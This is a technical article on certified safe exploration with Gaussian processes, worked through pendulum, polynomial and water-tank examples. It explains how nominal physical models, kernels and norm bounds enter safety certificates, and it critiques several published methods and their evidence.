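# Physical models and earlier tasks as prior knowledge in certified safe exploration

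## Safe exploration with learned models, and where prior knowledge enters

Safe exploration is the task of collecting data from a real system while keeping a safety constraint satisfied throughout. It arises when people must experiment to learn how a machine or a patient responds, and some of the possible experiments would do damage. Engineers face this problem when they tune a drone's controller, as do clinicians when they look for the best electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord. Ordinary trial and error is poorly suited to these cases because people learn which actions fail by taking them.

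Some safe exploration methods provide a mathematical certificate of safety. Before each trial, an algorithm uses the data collected so far to compute a set of actions that are safe with a stated probability, such as 99%, and it acts only within that set. The data and computing needed for these certificates increase steeply with the number of variables. Users therefore try to reduce what the algorithm must learn by starting from a physical model of the system or from experience with similar systems. Because the certificate then depends on this prior knowledge, it is only as reliable as that knowledge.

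### A pendulum that must not fall

A standard test case is the inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep balanced upright. The motor's torque is limited, so beyond some angle the motor cannot stop the rod from falling. Measurements from many angles and speeds would help a learner that does not know the exact mass and friction, but the ones it lacks lie closer to the point where the motor can no longer prevent a fall.

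Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) simulated this case in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. They write the next state as h(x, u) + g(x, u), where x is the current state (angle and angular velocity), u is the torque, h is a nominal model that the engineer has before learning starts, and g is that model's unknown error. Their nominal model was a linear approximation with too small a mass and no friction. A controller designed on it kept the pendulum upright only from a small range of states, and exploration began from that range.

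To prove a larger range safe, the algorithm uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity v that is zero when the rod stands still upright and positive everywhere else. If every state with v below some level c leads to a state with lower v, a pendulum that starts below that level stays below it and comes to rest upright. Because the next state is uncertain, the algorithm requires the highest value of v that is plausible given the data to be lower than the current value. It finds the largest c that meets this requirement and certifies the region where v is below c. It then drives the pendulum to the most uncertain combination of state and torque in that region, measures the outcome and repeats. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum had not fallen.

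### Gaussian processes and the confidence band

What counts as "still plausible" comes from a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process (GP). A GP is a probability distribution over functions, and it gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every input. The user supplies a prior mean h, which is the best guess before any data, and a kernel k, which sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

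k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Its settings, called hyperparameters, are the variance s², which controls how far the function may range, and the lengthscale ℓ. In the *Regression* chapter of their textbook on GPs, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) describe the lengthscale as roughly the distance you must move in input space before the function can change significantly.

After n noisy measurements y₁, …, yₙ at inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the GP's mean and variance at any input x are:

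μₙ(x) = h(x) + kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ (yₙ − hₙ)

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ kₙ(x)

The vector kₙ(x) contains the kernel values between x and each measured input, and the matrix Kₙ contains the kernel values among the measured inputs. The vectors yₙ and hₙ contain the measurements and the prior mean at those inputs, λ is the noise variance the user specifies, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the observed deviations from it. The variance is the prior variance minus an amount that depends on how close the measured inputs are to x.

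On its own, σₙ(x) guarantees nothing about a real pendulum, because the pendulum's dynamics are a fixed function, not a random draw. A guarantee needs an assumption about that function, usually a bound B on its norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of kernel functions and the limits of such sums. For a sum f = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, ·), the squared norm is Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The norm increases with the function's size and roughness, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a generalized energy that penalizes high frequencies.

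Given the norm bound, the true function lies within βₙσₙ(x) of μₙ(x), at all inputs and after every number of measurements at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the width

β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where σ without an argument is the level of the measurement noise. They take the result from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, whose own formula has √2 in place of the 4, which makes the noise term nearly three times smaller. The term B allows for the error that would remain even with noiseless data, because the function may still bend between the measured points. The rest allows for noise. It contains the information gain γ, the most that n measurements could reveal about a function under this kernel. The band remains valid when the algorithm chooses each input in the light of earlier results, as any exploring algorithm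 must.

In the pendulum simulation, Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced this formula with a fixed β = 2 because the theoretical band was too conservative to learn quickly. They say this gives a high probability of safety at each state separately, not over all states jointly. Their run therefore shows the method working but does not test the theorem.

### From the band to a certified safe set

A made-up example shows how the band determines which settings can be tried. An engineer tunes a single feedback gain x on the pendulum, measured from its factory setting at x = 0. Let f(x) be the safety margin, which is how many degrees short of the point of no return the rod stays at its worst moment in a trial. A gain is safe if f(x) ≥ 0, and the certified safe set contains every gain at which the lower edge of the band, μₙ(x) − βₙσₙ(x), is at least zero.

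This example uses a prior mean of zero, s = 10 degrees, ℓ = 1, B = 2, a noise level of 0.1 degrees and δ = 0.01. The GP's noise variance λ is set to 1, more than the true noise, because Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem requires a value of at least one, as Fiedler and colleagues point out. Each measurement then adds at most ½ ln(1 + s²/λ) ≈ 2.31 to γ, so 2.31 times the number of measurements is a simple upper limit on γ to put into the formula.

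| Trials so far | Latest gain tried | Margin observed | β | Certified gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 2.95 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 15° | 3.13 | −0.44 to 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 16° | 3.28 | −0.50 to 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 12° | 3.42 | −0.50 to 1.25 |

Before the first trial, the band runs from −29.5 to +29.5 degrees at every gain, so no gain can be certified as safe. The engineer has to know from another source that the factory setting is safe, and that knowledge is the initial safe set. One trial at that setting narrows the band at x = 0 to between 11.7 and 18.0 degrees. At x = 0.44 the prediction is still about 13.5 degrees, but the band is so much wider that its lower edge is barely above zero, which puts the right-hand limit of the safe range near there. A second trial inside this range moves the limit to 0.99, and a third moves it to 1.25.

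The loop in this example is, in outline, the SafeOpt algorithm. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for what is now called safe Bayesian optimization, which means tuning a few parameters by trial while avoiding settings that might break a constraint. SafeOpt looks for the best setting as well as for safe ones. In each round it marks two groups within the certified set. The expanders are settings whose measurement could enlarge the set, and the maximizers are settings that could still turn out to be the best. It then tries the setting in either group with the widest band. It also intersects each new band with all the earlier ones. Without that step, the third trial above would have pulled the left-hand limit in slightly, because β grew by more than the uncertainty there fell.

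The original SafeOpt uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how steeply f can change, to extend safety from one setting to the next. If the lower edge of the band at a certified setting is 11.7 degrees and f changes by at most 20 degrees per unit of gain, then every setting within 0.58 of it is safe. The norm bound in the example implies this same slope, Bs/ℓ = 20, by an inequality that Chowdhury and Gopalan use to explain why the norm measures smoothness. Combining the Lipschitz test with the band test certifies more settings than either alone. In robotics, many users drop L and rely only on the band. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, did this when they tuned the controller of a four-rotor drone.

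Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds a nearly optimal one among those it can safely reach. If an unsafe stretch separates the starting point from the good settings, and the slope limit cannot show that those settings are safe, neither SafeOpt nor any other algorithm with the same knowledge will find them from that starting point.

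### What the variance leaves out

The formula for σₙ²(x) contains the inputs x₁, …, xₙ but none of the observed values, which Rasmussen and Williams note is a property of the Gaussian distribution. This matters for safety because data that contradict the assumptions do not widen the band. If the three trials in the table had returned 15, −40 and 90 degrees, the band would have moved up and down with the data, but σₙ would not have changed at any gain. Those readings would have shown the assumptions to be badly wrong, since no function with a norm of 2 under this kernel can leave the range from −20 to 20. The band's width depends on how densely the algorithm has sampled under the assumed kernel, so it cannot show whether that kernel suits the system. The observed values can affect the variance if the user refits the hyperparameters to them, but the theorem assumes a kernel fixed in advance.

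The prior mean h is also missing from the formula, so an excellent nominal model and a useless one give the same σₙ(x) after the same measurements. A better model leaves a smaller error to learn, which can justify a smaller norm bound or kernel variance, but the user has to make that change and be right that it is justified.

### Why dimension hurts

Part of the difficulty is computational. The Lyapunov argument requires v to fall at every state in a region, but a computer can check only finitely many. Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid of states and require v to fall by an extra margin, proportional to the grid spacing, to cover the states in between. With 100 points per axis, the pendulum's two state variables give 10,000 grid points. A rigid body in free flight has twelve state variables, which give 10²⁴. SafeOpt also works on a finite list of settings, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe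 (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, call gridding prohibitive even in moderate dimensions.

Statistically, more inputs make certification harder because the information gain γ grows faster with the number of measurements n. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared exponential and have a smoothness setting ν, γ grows roughly as n^(d/(2ν + d)), where d is the number of inputs. With the common choice ν = 5/2, the exponent is 0.17 for one input and 0.71 for twelve. A larger γ widens the band, so less can be certified as safe.

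The exploration theorem by Berkenkamp and colleagues guarantees that the safe region will grow to its full extent once n/(β²γ) exceeds a certain constant. Since β² grows in proportion to γ, the ratio behaves like n/γ², and for ν = 5/2 it rises with n only if there are fewer than five inputs. The pendulum has three (angle, velocity and torque). With five or more inputs, the condition may never hold, and the theorem then guarantees no progress. The safety guarantee still applies because it holds at every n, so a learner with many inputs can remain safe without ever expanding its initial safe region.

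In *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) show that no proof can remove γ from the confidence band for every kernel. They construct a kernel on a two-dimensional domain, and a rule for choosing the inputs, for which the error reaches the order of √γ standard deviations. Whether the Matérn and squared exponential kernels allow a tighter band is still open. For now, the practical way to shrink γ is to assume more about the function.

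### Why some prior assumption is unavoidable

Without assumptions about the margin, no algorithm, GP-based or not, can certify an untested gain as safe. Take any finite set of trials, all safe, and two neighbouring gains among them. Compare the true margin f with a second function that equals f everywhere except in a narrow interval between those two gains, where it falls far below zero. Both functions produce the same measurements, so an algorithm that certifies the interval when f is true will also certify it when the second function is true, and trying a gain there will then break the pendulum. More trials narrow the gaps between tested gains but never close them. Sui and colleagues call the problem without assumptions "clearly a hopeless task", and add that the algorithm would not even have a way to choose where to begin.

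The norm bound rules out such spikes. Under the squared exponential kernel, a Gaussian-shaped dip narrower than ℓ/√2 has an infinite norm, however shallow it is. In the example, ℓ = 1, so the bound excludes every such dip narrower than about 0.71. If the engineer had chosen ℓ = 0.1, dips as narrow as 0.07 would be possible, and the first trial would have certified only gains within 0.044 of the factory setting, instead of 0.44. The observation of 15 degrees is the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference in what the engineer may try next comes entirely from the lengthscale.

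Measurements also cannot confirm that the bound B is large enough, because an unseen spike would raise the function's norm without appearing in the data. They can refute a value of B that is too small, since any function that fits the data needs at least a certain norm. If B is too low, the certificate is void. A Lipschitz constant is easier for an engineer to interpret than an RKHS norm, but a bound on it is also a claim about places where nobody has measured.

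### The five entry points

Prior knowledge enters most visibly through the GP's prior mean. If an engineer uses a nominal model as the mean, the GP only has to learn the residual, which is the difference between the true system and the model. The variance formula does not depend on the mean, so the model narrows the confidence band only if it allows a smaller norm bound or kernel variance.

The choice of inputs can matter more. If the engineer knows that the pendulum model is missing only friction, and that friction depends only on velocity, then the unknown part has one input instead of three, and γ grows far more slowly. But the band then does not allow for an error that also depends on angle.

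The kernel and B together express the assumptions about smoothness, and few users can derive the kernel's settings from first principles. The SafeOpt experiments used earlier data to choose them. For the spinal cord application, Sui and colleagues fitted the kernel to 351 recorded stimulations in rats, covering 126 electrode configurations. For a film recommendation task, they built it from the ratings of other users. A laboratory with a new device and no earlier data could not choose a kernel in this way.

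Method development has not removed the need for an initial safe set. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a method for environments whose outcomes are partly random, begins from a given set of safe states and expands it with a GP. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest designing the initial controller on the nominal model, reasoning that most models are accurate near the operating point and less accurate further away. The same physical model then supplies both the GP mean and the starting set, so one error in it can make both wrong.

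The last place prior knowledge enters is the backup policy, a cautious controller that takes over when the learner can no longer show that its own action is safe. In the pendulum method, the backup is the controller the algorithm most recently certified, and it takes over at the edge of the certified region. Some earlier methods assumed a backup that was safe everywhere and known from the start, but Berkenkamp and colleagues object that it is unclear how to find one.

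## Learning only the error of a nominal model

An engineer who has a nominal model can subtract its predictions from the measurements, so that the GP has only the difference to learn. In the notation of the pendulum example, the true system is

f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u),

where h is the nominal model and g is the residual. The equation assumes nothing about the system, because g is simply f − h. The assumptions come afterwards, when the engineer chooses a kernel and a norm bound for g.

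There are two ways to carry out the subtraction. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, subtract h from each measured next state, fit a GP with a prior mean of zero to the differences, and add h back to its predictions. Berkenkamp and colleagues fit a GP to the next states directly and use h as its prior mean. If z stands for the pair (x, u), the first route predicts

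h(z) + kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ (yₙ − hₙ),

which is exactly the posterior mean of a GP whose prior mean is h. The variance is the same too, since it contains neither h nor the measured values. Both routes therefore give the same confidence band.

Far from all measurements, the entries of kₙ(z) approach zero and the prediction returns to h(z). Without a nominal model, it would return to zero. Maiworm, Limon and Findeisen (2019) point out in *Online learning-based Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Models and Stability Guarantees* that a prior mean of zero is a very common choice. It is a poor choice for a GP that predicts a pendulum's next state, because zero then means that the pendulum is upright and motionless, which is the most optimistic guess possible.

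The pendulum also shows what a residual can contain. Berkenkamp and colleagues do not state the masses they used, but notebook.community's *inverted pendulum*, a copy of code for an earlier version of the experiment, has a true mass of 0.15 kg and a nominal mass of 0.1 kg. The rod is 0.5 m long, and the friction coefficient is 0.05 in the true system and zero in the model. If ψ is the angle from upright in radians, ψ̇ the angular velocity and u the torque, these values give the following angular accelerations:

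- true system: 19.6 sin ψ − 1.3 ψ̇ + 26.7 u
- linear nominal model: 19.6 ψ + 40 u
- residual: 19.6 (sin ψ − ψ) − 1.3 ψ̇ − 13.3 u

The wrong mass does not affect the gravity term, because mass cancels there, but it makes the motor 1.5 times as effective in the model as in reality. Replacing the sine with a straight line causes an error of only 0.4 rad/s² at an angle of 0.5 radians, while the wrong mass causes an error of 6.7 rad/s² at a torque of 0.5 newton-metres. Most of what the GP has to learn is therefore linear in the torque u.

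### What else the pendulum method takes from the model

Berkenkamp and colleagues also take the first controller, and with it the initial safe set, from the nominal model. They choose the controller that would be optimal if h were exact. Its cost-to-go, the total cost it would incur from a given state, serves as the candidate Lyapunov function v, a natural choice because it decreases with each step. For mechanical systems, the energy of the nominal model is another candidate. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016), which presents an earlier version of the method, uses a linear controller designed on the nominal model and a quadratic v.

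A model error affects these in different ways. The algorithm tests v and the controller against the confidence band, so a badly chosen v or a weak controller makes the certified region small but does not produce a false certificate. Nothing tests the initial safe set before the first trial. With the masses above, a controller must apply more than 0.49 newton-metres per radian of tilt to balance the nominal pendulum, and more than 0.74 to balance the real one. A controller that applied 0.6 would balance the nominal pendulum but not the real one.

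The test that the algorithm applies at each grid state x, with u the controller's torque there, is

v(μ(x, u)) + L_v β σ(x, u) < v(x) − L_Δ τ.

The left side is an upper limit on v at the next state, where L_v is the steepest slope of v. On the right side, τ is the grid spacing, and L_Δ τ is a margin that covers the states between grid points. Here L_Δ = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v, where L_f and L_π limit how steeply the dynamics and the controller can change. Berkenkamp and colleagues bound L_f by L_h + L_g, the steepness of the nominal model plus that of the residual. A better nominal model reduces L_g but does not remove L_h. Subtracting the nominal model can therefore narrow the band, but it does little to reduce the number of grid points, which was the computational part of the scaling problem.

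Before each round of certification and measurement, the algorithm adjusts the controller by gradient descent to reduce the predicted cost plus a penalty for states that fail the test. An exploratory torque has to meet a weaker condition than the controller does. It may raise v as long as the highest plausible value of v at the next state is at most the certified level c, because the controller can take over from there. If an adjustment shrinks the certified region, the user can go back to the previous controller. This practical version keeps the safety guarantee, but the proof that exploration will eventually reach the largest possible region no longer applies.

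The controller in the experiment was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The first controller worked only near upright because it applied too little torque, as expected from the residual above. Berkenkamp and colleagues plot the initial safe region and the larger one certified after 50 measurements, but they give no areas. The experiment shows that exploration can correct errors in mass and friction. Because they used the same nominal model throughout, it doesn't show how much slower or smaller the expansion would have been with a worse model or none.

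Koller and colleagues use the same decomposition for excursions outside the safe set. Before each action, their controller plans a path of T steps that must end in a given safe set. It encloses the possible states along the path in ellipsoids, which it computes from a linearised h and the confidence band for g. If it finds no new path, it follows the rest of the previous one, and then a backup controller takes over. On a simulated pendulum with the same kind of nominal model and 25 initial measurements, T = 4 worked best. With T = 1 the learner could go only one step beyond the safe set, and its information gain soon levelled off. With T = 5 the ellipsoids grew so large that few paths qualified. They chose the safe set as a conservative approximation of the region where the backup controller actually works, a region that an engineer with only the nominal model would not know.

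### How far a smaller norm bound narrows the band

Subtraction helps the guarantee by justifying a smaller norm bound B. The information gain γ does not change, because it depends on the kernel and on the inputs, and the values of the function do not enter into it. The effect on the band follows from the formula β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)). Suppose that the measurement noise is σ = 0.1, that δ = 0.01, and that a good nominal model lets the engineer reduce B from 10 to 2:

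| | γ = 20 | γ = 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| β with B = 10 | 12.0 | 27.9 |
| β with B = 2 | 4.0 | 19.9 |

The reduction is 8 in both columns. With γ = 20, the band becomes a third as wide. With γ = 2000, it becomes only 29% narrower, because the nominal model does not affect the noise term, which contributes 17.9. In the exploration theorem, progress depends on n/(β²γ), so the difference is larger. For a given number of measurements, the smaller B raises this ratio ninefold in the first case and twofold in the second. A nominal model therefore helps most in problems with few inputs, which were already easier. In problems with many inputs, γ itself has to be reduced, for example by restricting what g may depend on.

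The engineer could instead keep B and lower the kernel's variance, which reduces γ but slows learning from each trial. Dividing the variance by 25 makes the norm of any given function five times larger, so a residual with a norm of 2 has a norm of 10. Before any data, the B part of the band is as wide as it was with the original variance and B = 2. Each measurement then narrows it less, as if the engineer had declared the noise variance λ to be 25 times larger.

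A nominal model does not always reduce the norm. Suppose the true function is a single kernel-shaped bump of height 10, with s = 1, so its norm is 10. A nominal bump of height 8 in the right place leaves a residual with norm 2. If the nominal bump is one lengthscale off, the residual's norm is √(100 + 64 − 160e^(−1/2)) ≈ 8.2, so most of the benefit is lost. At two lengthscales it is 11.9, which is worse than having no model. With either offset, a band computed with B = 2 would be far too narrow.

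### Residuals with no finite norm

The theorem also requires the residual to have a finite norm, which many ordinary functions lack under the squared exponential kernel. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2006), in *An explicit description of the reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, proved that this kernel's function space contains no nonzero constants. It contains no other polynomials either.

This can be checked with a formula from Minh (2012), *Further Properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. For s = 1 and ℓ = 1, a function written as e^(−x²/2) Σ wₖxᵏ has squared norm Σ k! wₖ². For f(x) = x², the series must equal x²e^(x²/2), and the non-zero terms of the squared norm are 2, 6, 11.25, 17.5 and so on. These terms keep growing, so the sum is infinite. The norm is still infinite if x is restricted to a short interval, because the values of a function in this space on any interval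 determine it everywhere.

A system with a linear trend therefore has no valid B under this kernel, but subtracting the trend can create one. For example, 3x plus a kernel-shaped bump of height 10 has an infinite norm, and subtracting 3x reduces it to 10. The subtracted slope must be exact, because a nominal slope of 2.9 would leave 0.1x in the residual and the norm would still be infinite.

The pendulum fails this condition because its residual contains linear terms in velocity and torque. Correct values for mass and friction would remove those terms but leave 19.6 (sin ψ − ψ), which also has an infinite norm. Karvonen (2021) shows in *Bumps and polynomials in RKHSs of translation-invariant kernels* that this is because functions in the squared exponential space are analytic and tend to zero at infinity, while the only analytic continuation of sin ψ − ψ does not tend to zero.

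An infinite norm invalidates the guarantee, because no finite B is correct, but the GP's predictions can still be good. Functions in the space can approximate x² closely on a bounded interval. Truncating the series above gives such approximations, and their norms increase as the fit improves. Matérn kernels avoid the problem on bounded sets, where Karvonen shows that their spaces contain all polynomials, but γ grows faster because these kernels allow rougher functions. For the pendulum, Berkenkamp and colleagues combined linear and Matérn kernels, which together can accommodate all three terms of the residual.

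### A linear model with a learned residual

Many industrial plants come with nothing better than a linear model that is accurate near one operating point. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, start from exactly this. The authors, from the engineering company ABB and the KTH university in Stockholm, write the system as

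ẋ = Ax + Cu + g(x),

where the matrices A and C are known and a GP with a prior mean of zero learns g during operation. A standard design method for linear systems, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), supplies a controller u_lin and a quadratic Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx.

At every sampling instant, a small optimization problem selects the input. It minimizes

‖u − u_lin(x)‖² + ρs

subject to the limits on u, to s ≥ 0 and to

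∇V(x)ᵀ(Ax + Cu + μ(x)) + βσ(x)‖∇V(x)‖ + αV(x) ≤ s.

The first term of the constraint is the predicted rate of change of V, and the second is the most that an error within the band could add to it. With s = 0, V must fall at a relative rate of at least α even in the worst case. The slack variable s relaxes this requirement, at a penalty of ρ per unit, so that the problem has a solution even where no input can meet the requirement. Because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear in u and s, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. The controller checks only the current state, so it needs no grid over the state space to choose an input. This saves computation compared with the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, but the check does not cover a whole region.

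Tonini and colleagues describe the program as maximizing information gain, and to this end they propose subtracting from the cost a term proportional to σ at the current state. That term does not depend on u, so it does not affect which input the program selects. In the simulations, exploration comes from a separate rule that chooses targets by weighing the GP's prediction against its uncertainty. The quadratic program then acts as a safety filter on the way to each target.

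### Whether the certified set is invariant

Let S be the set of all states within the constraints at which the program has a solution with s = 0. According to the accompanying theorem, a system starting in S stays in S, and so within the constraints, with probability at least 1 − δ per step. According to the proof, V cannot increase, so the state remains in a level set of V, a region of the form V(x) ≤ c. But S is not a level set, because it contains whichever states pass the test, and these can form a region of any shape.

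The theorem in fact contradicts its own constraint. It uses a sampled-time version that adds a fixed allowance e for discretization error, and with s = 0 this version reads

V(predicted next state) + uncertainty margin + e ≤ (1 − α)V(x).

The first two terms are never negative, so x can pass only if V(x) ≥ e/(1 − α). States with smaller V, including the target itself, are outside S. In the proof, V shrinks by at least the fraction α at every step, so the system must eventually enter those states. For any positive e, S is therefore not invariant.

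Leaving S towards the target is harmless in practice, but leaving it across the outer boundary can be harmful. In the two-variable test system described below, the LQR settings that Tonini and colleagues report make V proportional to 2.65x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 0.65x₂². The level set through a state at rest with displacement x₁ = 1 extends to velocities x₂ of 3.1, so V can fall while the velocity rises past a limit of, say, 2. The standard fix is to certify only a level set that fits inside the constraints and in which every state passes the test, apart from a small neighbourhood of the target. Berkenkamp and colleagues do this with their level c. Tonini and colleagues draw such an ellipse in their plots, but their theorem does not require it.

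The slack variable weakens the guarantee further. The theorem covers only steps with s = 0, but the controller applies its input at every step and has no backup policy. Tonini and colleagues expect a large ρ to keep s at zero unless a violation is unavoidable. For a single input, suppose V must fall faster than it would under u_lin by an amount r, and each unit of extra input adds b to the rate of decrease. The program makes the full correction only if ρ ≥ 2r/b². Near states where the input hardly affects V, b is close to zero and no fixed ρ is large enough, so the program returns a positive s even though a safe input exists. Tonini and colleagues do not report how often s was positive in their simulations.

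The theorem also assumes a valid confidence band. Tonini and colleagues cite a formula for β that, like the one above, includes B and γ, but their simulations use fixed values of 2.5373 and 2.797. These equal √(2 ln 25) and √(2 ln 50), so they don't depend on B or γ. The second value is what a simple Gaussian tail bound gives for a risk of 0.06 divided among three variables, at one state and one moment. If each step of a 2,000-step run carried a risk of 0.06, adding up the risks would give no useful bound on the whole run. Keeping the total at 0.06 would require a risk of 0.00003 per step. They acknowledge that their guarantee holds step by step and does not account for accumulated risk.

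### Coverage in the polynomial and three-tank tests

Tonini and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. The first is a two-state polynomial system, ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −2x₂ + x₂² + u, in which the residual is exactly x₂². The second has three connected water tanks, each with an adjustable outlet valve, and the controller must keep every water level between 45% and 87%.

Neither residual meets the norm assumption for all the kernels compared. As shown above, x₂² has an infinite norm under the squared exponential kernel, although its norm is finite under a Matérn kernel on a bounded range. In the tanks, the flow between neighbours is proportional to the square root of the difference in level, so its slope is infinite where two levels are equal. No function with a finite norm under the squared exponential kernel or either of the two Matérn kernels can have an infinite slope. The runs began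 at such a point, with all three levels at 0.22 m. The outflow also depends on the valve opening times the square root of the level, but the learned g(x) takes only the levels as inputs.

They measured how often the true residual at test points lay within the GP's nominal 95% band. A well-calibrated model would have coverage close to 95%.

| Kernel | Polynomial: error (RMSE) | Polynomial: coverage | Tank 1 | Tank 2 | Tank 3 |
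|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.228 | 34.0% | 99.6% | 54.3% | 97.1% |
| Squared exponential, one lengthscale per input | 0.227 | 34.0% | 97.6% | 74.7% | 99.9% |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 0.843 | 27.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 0.375 | 74.5% | 99.5% | 93.6% | 100.0% |
| Squared exponential + Matérn 3/2 | 0.228 | 34.0% | 98.4% | 86.9% | 95.6% |
| Periodic + squared exponential | 0.228 | 34.0% | 98.9% | 73.2% | 100.0% |
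| Linear + squared exponential | 0.228 | 34.0% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 64.4% |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 0.000 | 100.0% | 94.8% | 81.5% | 88.1% |

On the polynomial system, the squared exponential kernel had a coverage of 34%, and its errors were typically five times its predicted standard deviation of 0.043. Multiplying by the safety factor β = 2.5373 gives a margin of 0.11, about half the typical error. The degree-2 polynomial kernel fitted the residual perfectly because the residual is a degree-2 polynomial, but an engineer would seldom know that in advance. The kernels also ranked differently on the two systems. Matérn 3/2 had the worst coverage on the polynomial system and the best on the tanks. Training time hardly affects the choice, since every kernel took between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds to train on the polynomial system.

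The tank controller acts once per second, but the exact GP took 66.5 seconds with 200 data points, so speed forced a compromise. A sparse GP, which summarizes the data in a few representative points, took 0.028 seconds with 20 such points. Its coverage averaged 94.5% but was 83.5% for tank 2. A certificate for the whole plant needs all three bands to hold at once, so its coverage could not exceed 83.5%. On the polynomial system, coverage was 5% for a sparse GP with 20 points and 90% for the exact GP.

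To correct such bands, Tonini and colleagues suggest multiplying σ by a factor chosen so that at least 95% of held-out points fall inside. For the squared exponential kernel on the polynomial, the factor would be roughly four to five. The band would then be far better calibrated on average, but the theorem requires it to hold at every state the system may visit, and such a band can still miss one test point in twenty.

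### Safe-set growth and the absence of violations

In the polynomial test, the learner explored for twelve iterations:

| Iteration | Training points | Coverage | Mean σ | Size of certified set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 37% | 0.177 | 3,993 |
| 2 | 400 | 37% | 0.177 | 3,867 |
| 3 | 700 | 37% | 0.177 | 3,900 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 100% | 0.117 | 4,958 |
| 7 | 1,900 | 100% | 0.084 | 5,095 |
| 10 | 2,800 | 100% | 0.052 | 5,076 |
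| 11 | 3,100 | 100% | 0.052 | 5,217 |
| 12 | 3,400 | 100% | 0.052 | 5,098 |

Over the whole run, the typical prediction error fell from 1.11 to 0.03 and the certified set grew by 27.7%, so nearly four-fifths of the final set was already certified at the start. Almost all the growth came in one jump between iterations 3 and 4. After that, the amount of data more than tripled, but the certified set grew by less than 3%. The accuracy and coverage figures change only every third iteration, which suggests that Tonini and colleagues updated the GP only that often.

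They report no violations in these twelve iterations or in five iterations on the tanks over about 2,000 seconds. Without the safety filter, the LQR controller left both the certified ellipse and the constraints on the polynomial system. On the tanks, the level in tank 3 fell to 44.8%, below the 45% limit. The target was 45.2%, so a very small overshoot was enough to break the constraint. The initial certificate for the tanks also has an error, because it includes levels down to 0.114 m in tank 3, while the list of plant parameters gives 0.12 m as the lowest safe level.

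No violation occurred in the first three polynomial iterations, even though the band contained the true residual at only 37% of test points. The certificate was unsound at that stage, so the system stayed safe for other reasons. The direction of the error probably helped. A GP with a prior mean of zero tends to underestimate x₂² away from its data. With the LQR settings above, an underestimate makes V fall faster than predicted wherever x₁ + 0.65x₂ is negative, which is half of all states. In the other half, an underestimate works against safety, but the controller may have had torque to spare there, or the targets may have kept the system away from the worst errors.

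Twelve runs without a violation would be weak evidence even if the runs were independent, and they are not, because each builds on the data from the one before. With independent runs, a true violation rate of 22% per run would still produce no violations in twelve runs one time in twenty. For the five tank iterations, the corresponding rate is 45%.

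## Restricting what the learned part depends on

The information gain γ accounts for most of the confidence band's width when there are many inputs, and a nominal model does not reduce it. To reduce γ, an engineer has to give the learned function fewer inputs or a more rigid form. Physics can justify either change, because engineers often know which of a model's equations are exact and which variables the uncertain terms depend on.

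### Which equations can be wrong

Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, describe a system by a nominal model plus a learned part that may have fewer inputs and outputs than the model has. In the notation used so far, and with noise left out, the next state is

x⁺ = h(x, u) + B_d g(z),

where z is a short list of quantities computed from x and u. The matrix B_d determines which state variables the error can affect. In the pendulum, the angle changes at the rate of the angular velocity by definition, so only the velocity equation can be wrong and B_d is the column (0, 1)ᵀ. If the model lacks only friction, z is the angular velocity alone.

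The training data for g are computed from the discrepancies between measurement and model as y = B_d†(x⁺ − h(x, u)). The pseudo-inverse B_d† gives the value of g that best fits each discrepancy and discards any part that no value of g can produce. An error in an equation declared exact is therefore absent from the GP's training data and does not widen the band. The engineer can check for such errors by computing the discarded part, (I − B_d B_d†)(x⁺ − h(x, u)), which should be no larger than the sensor noise.

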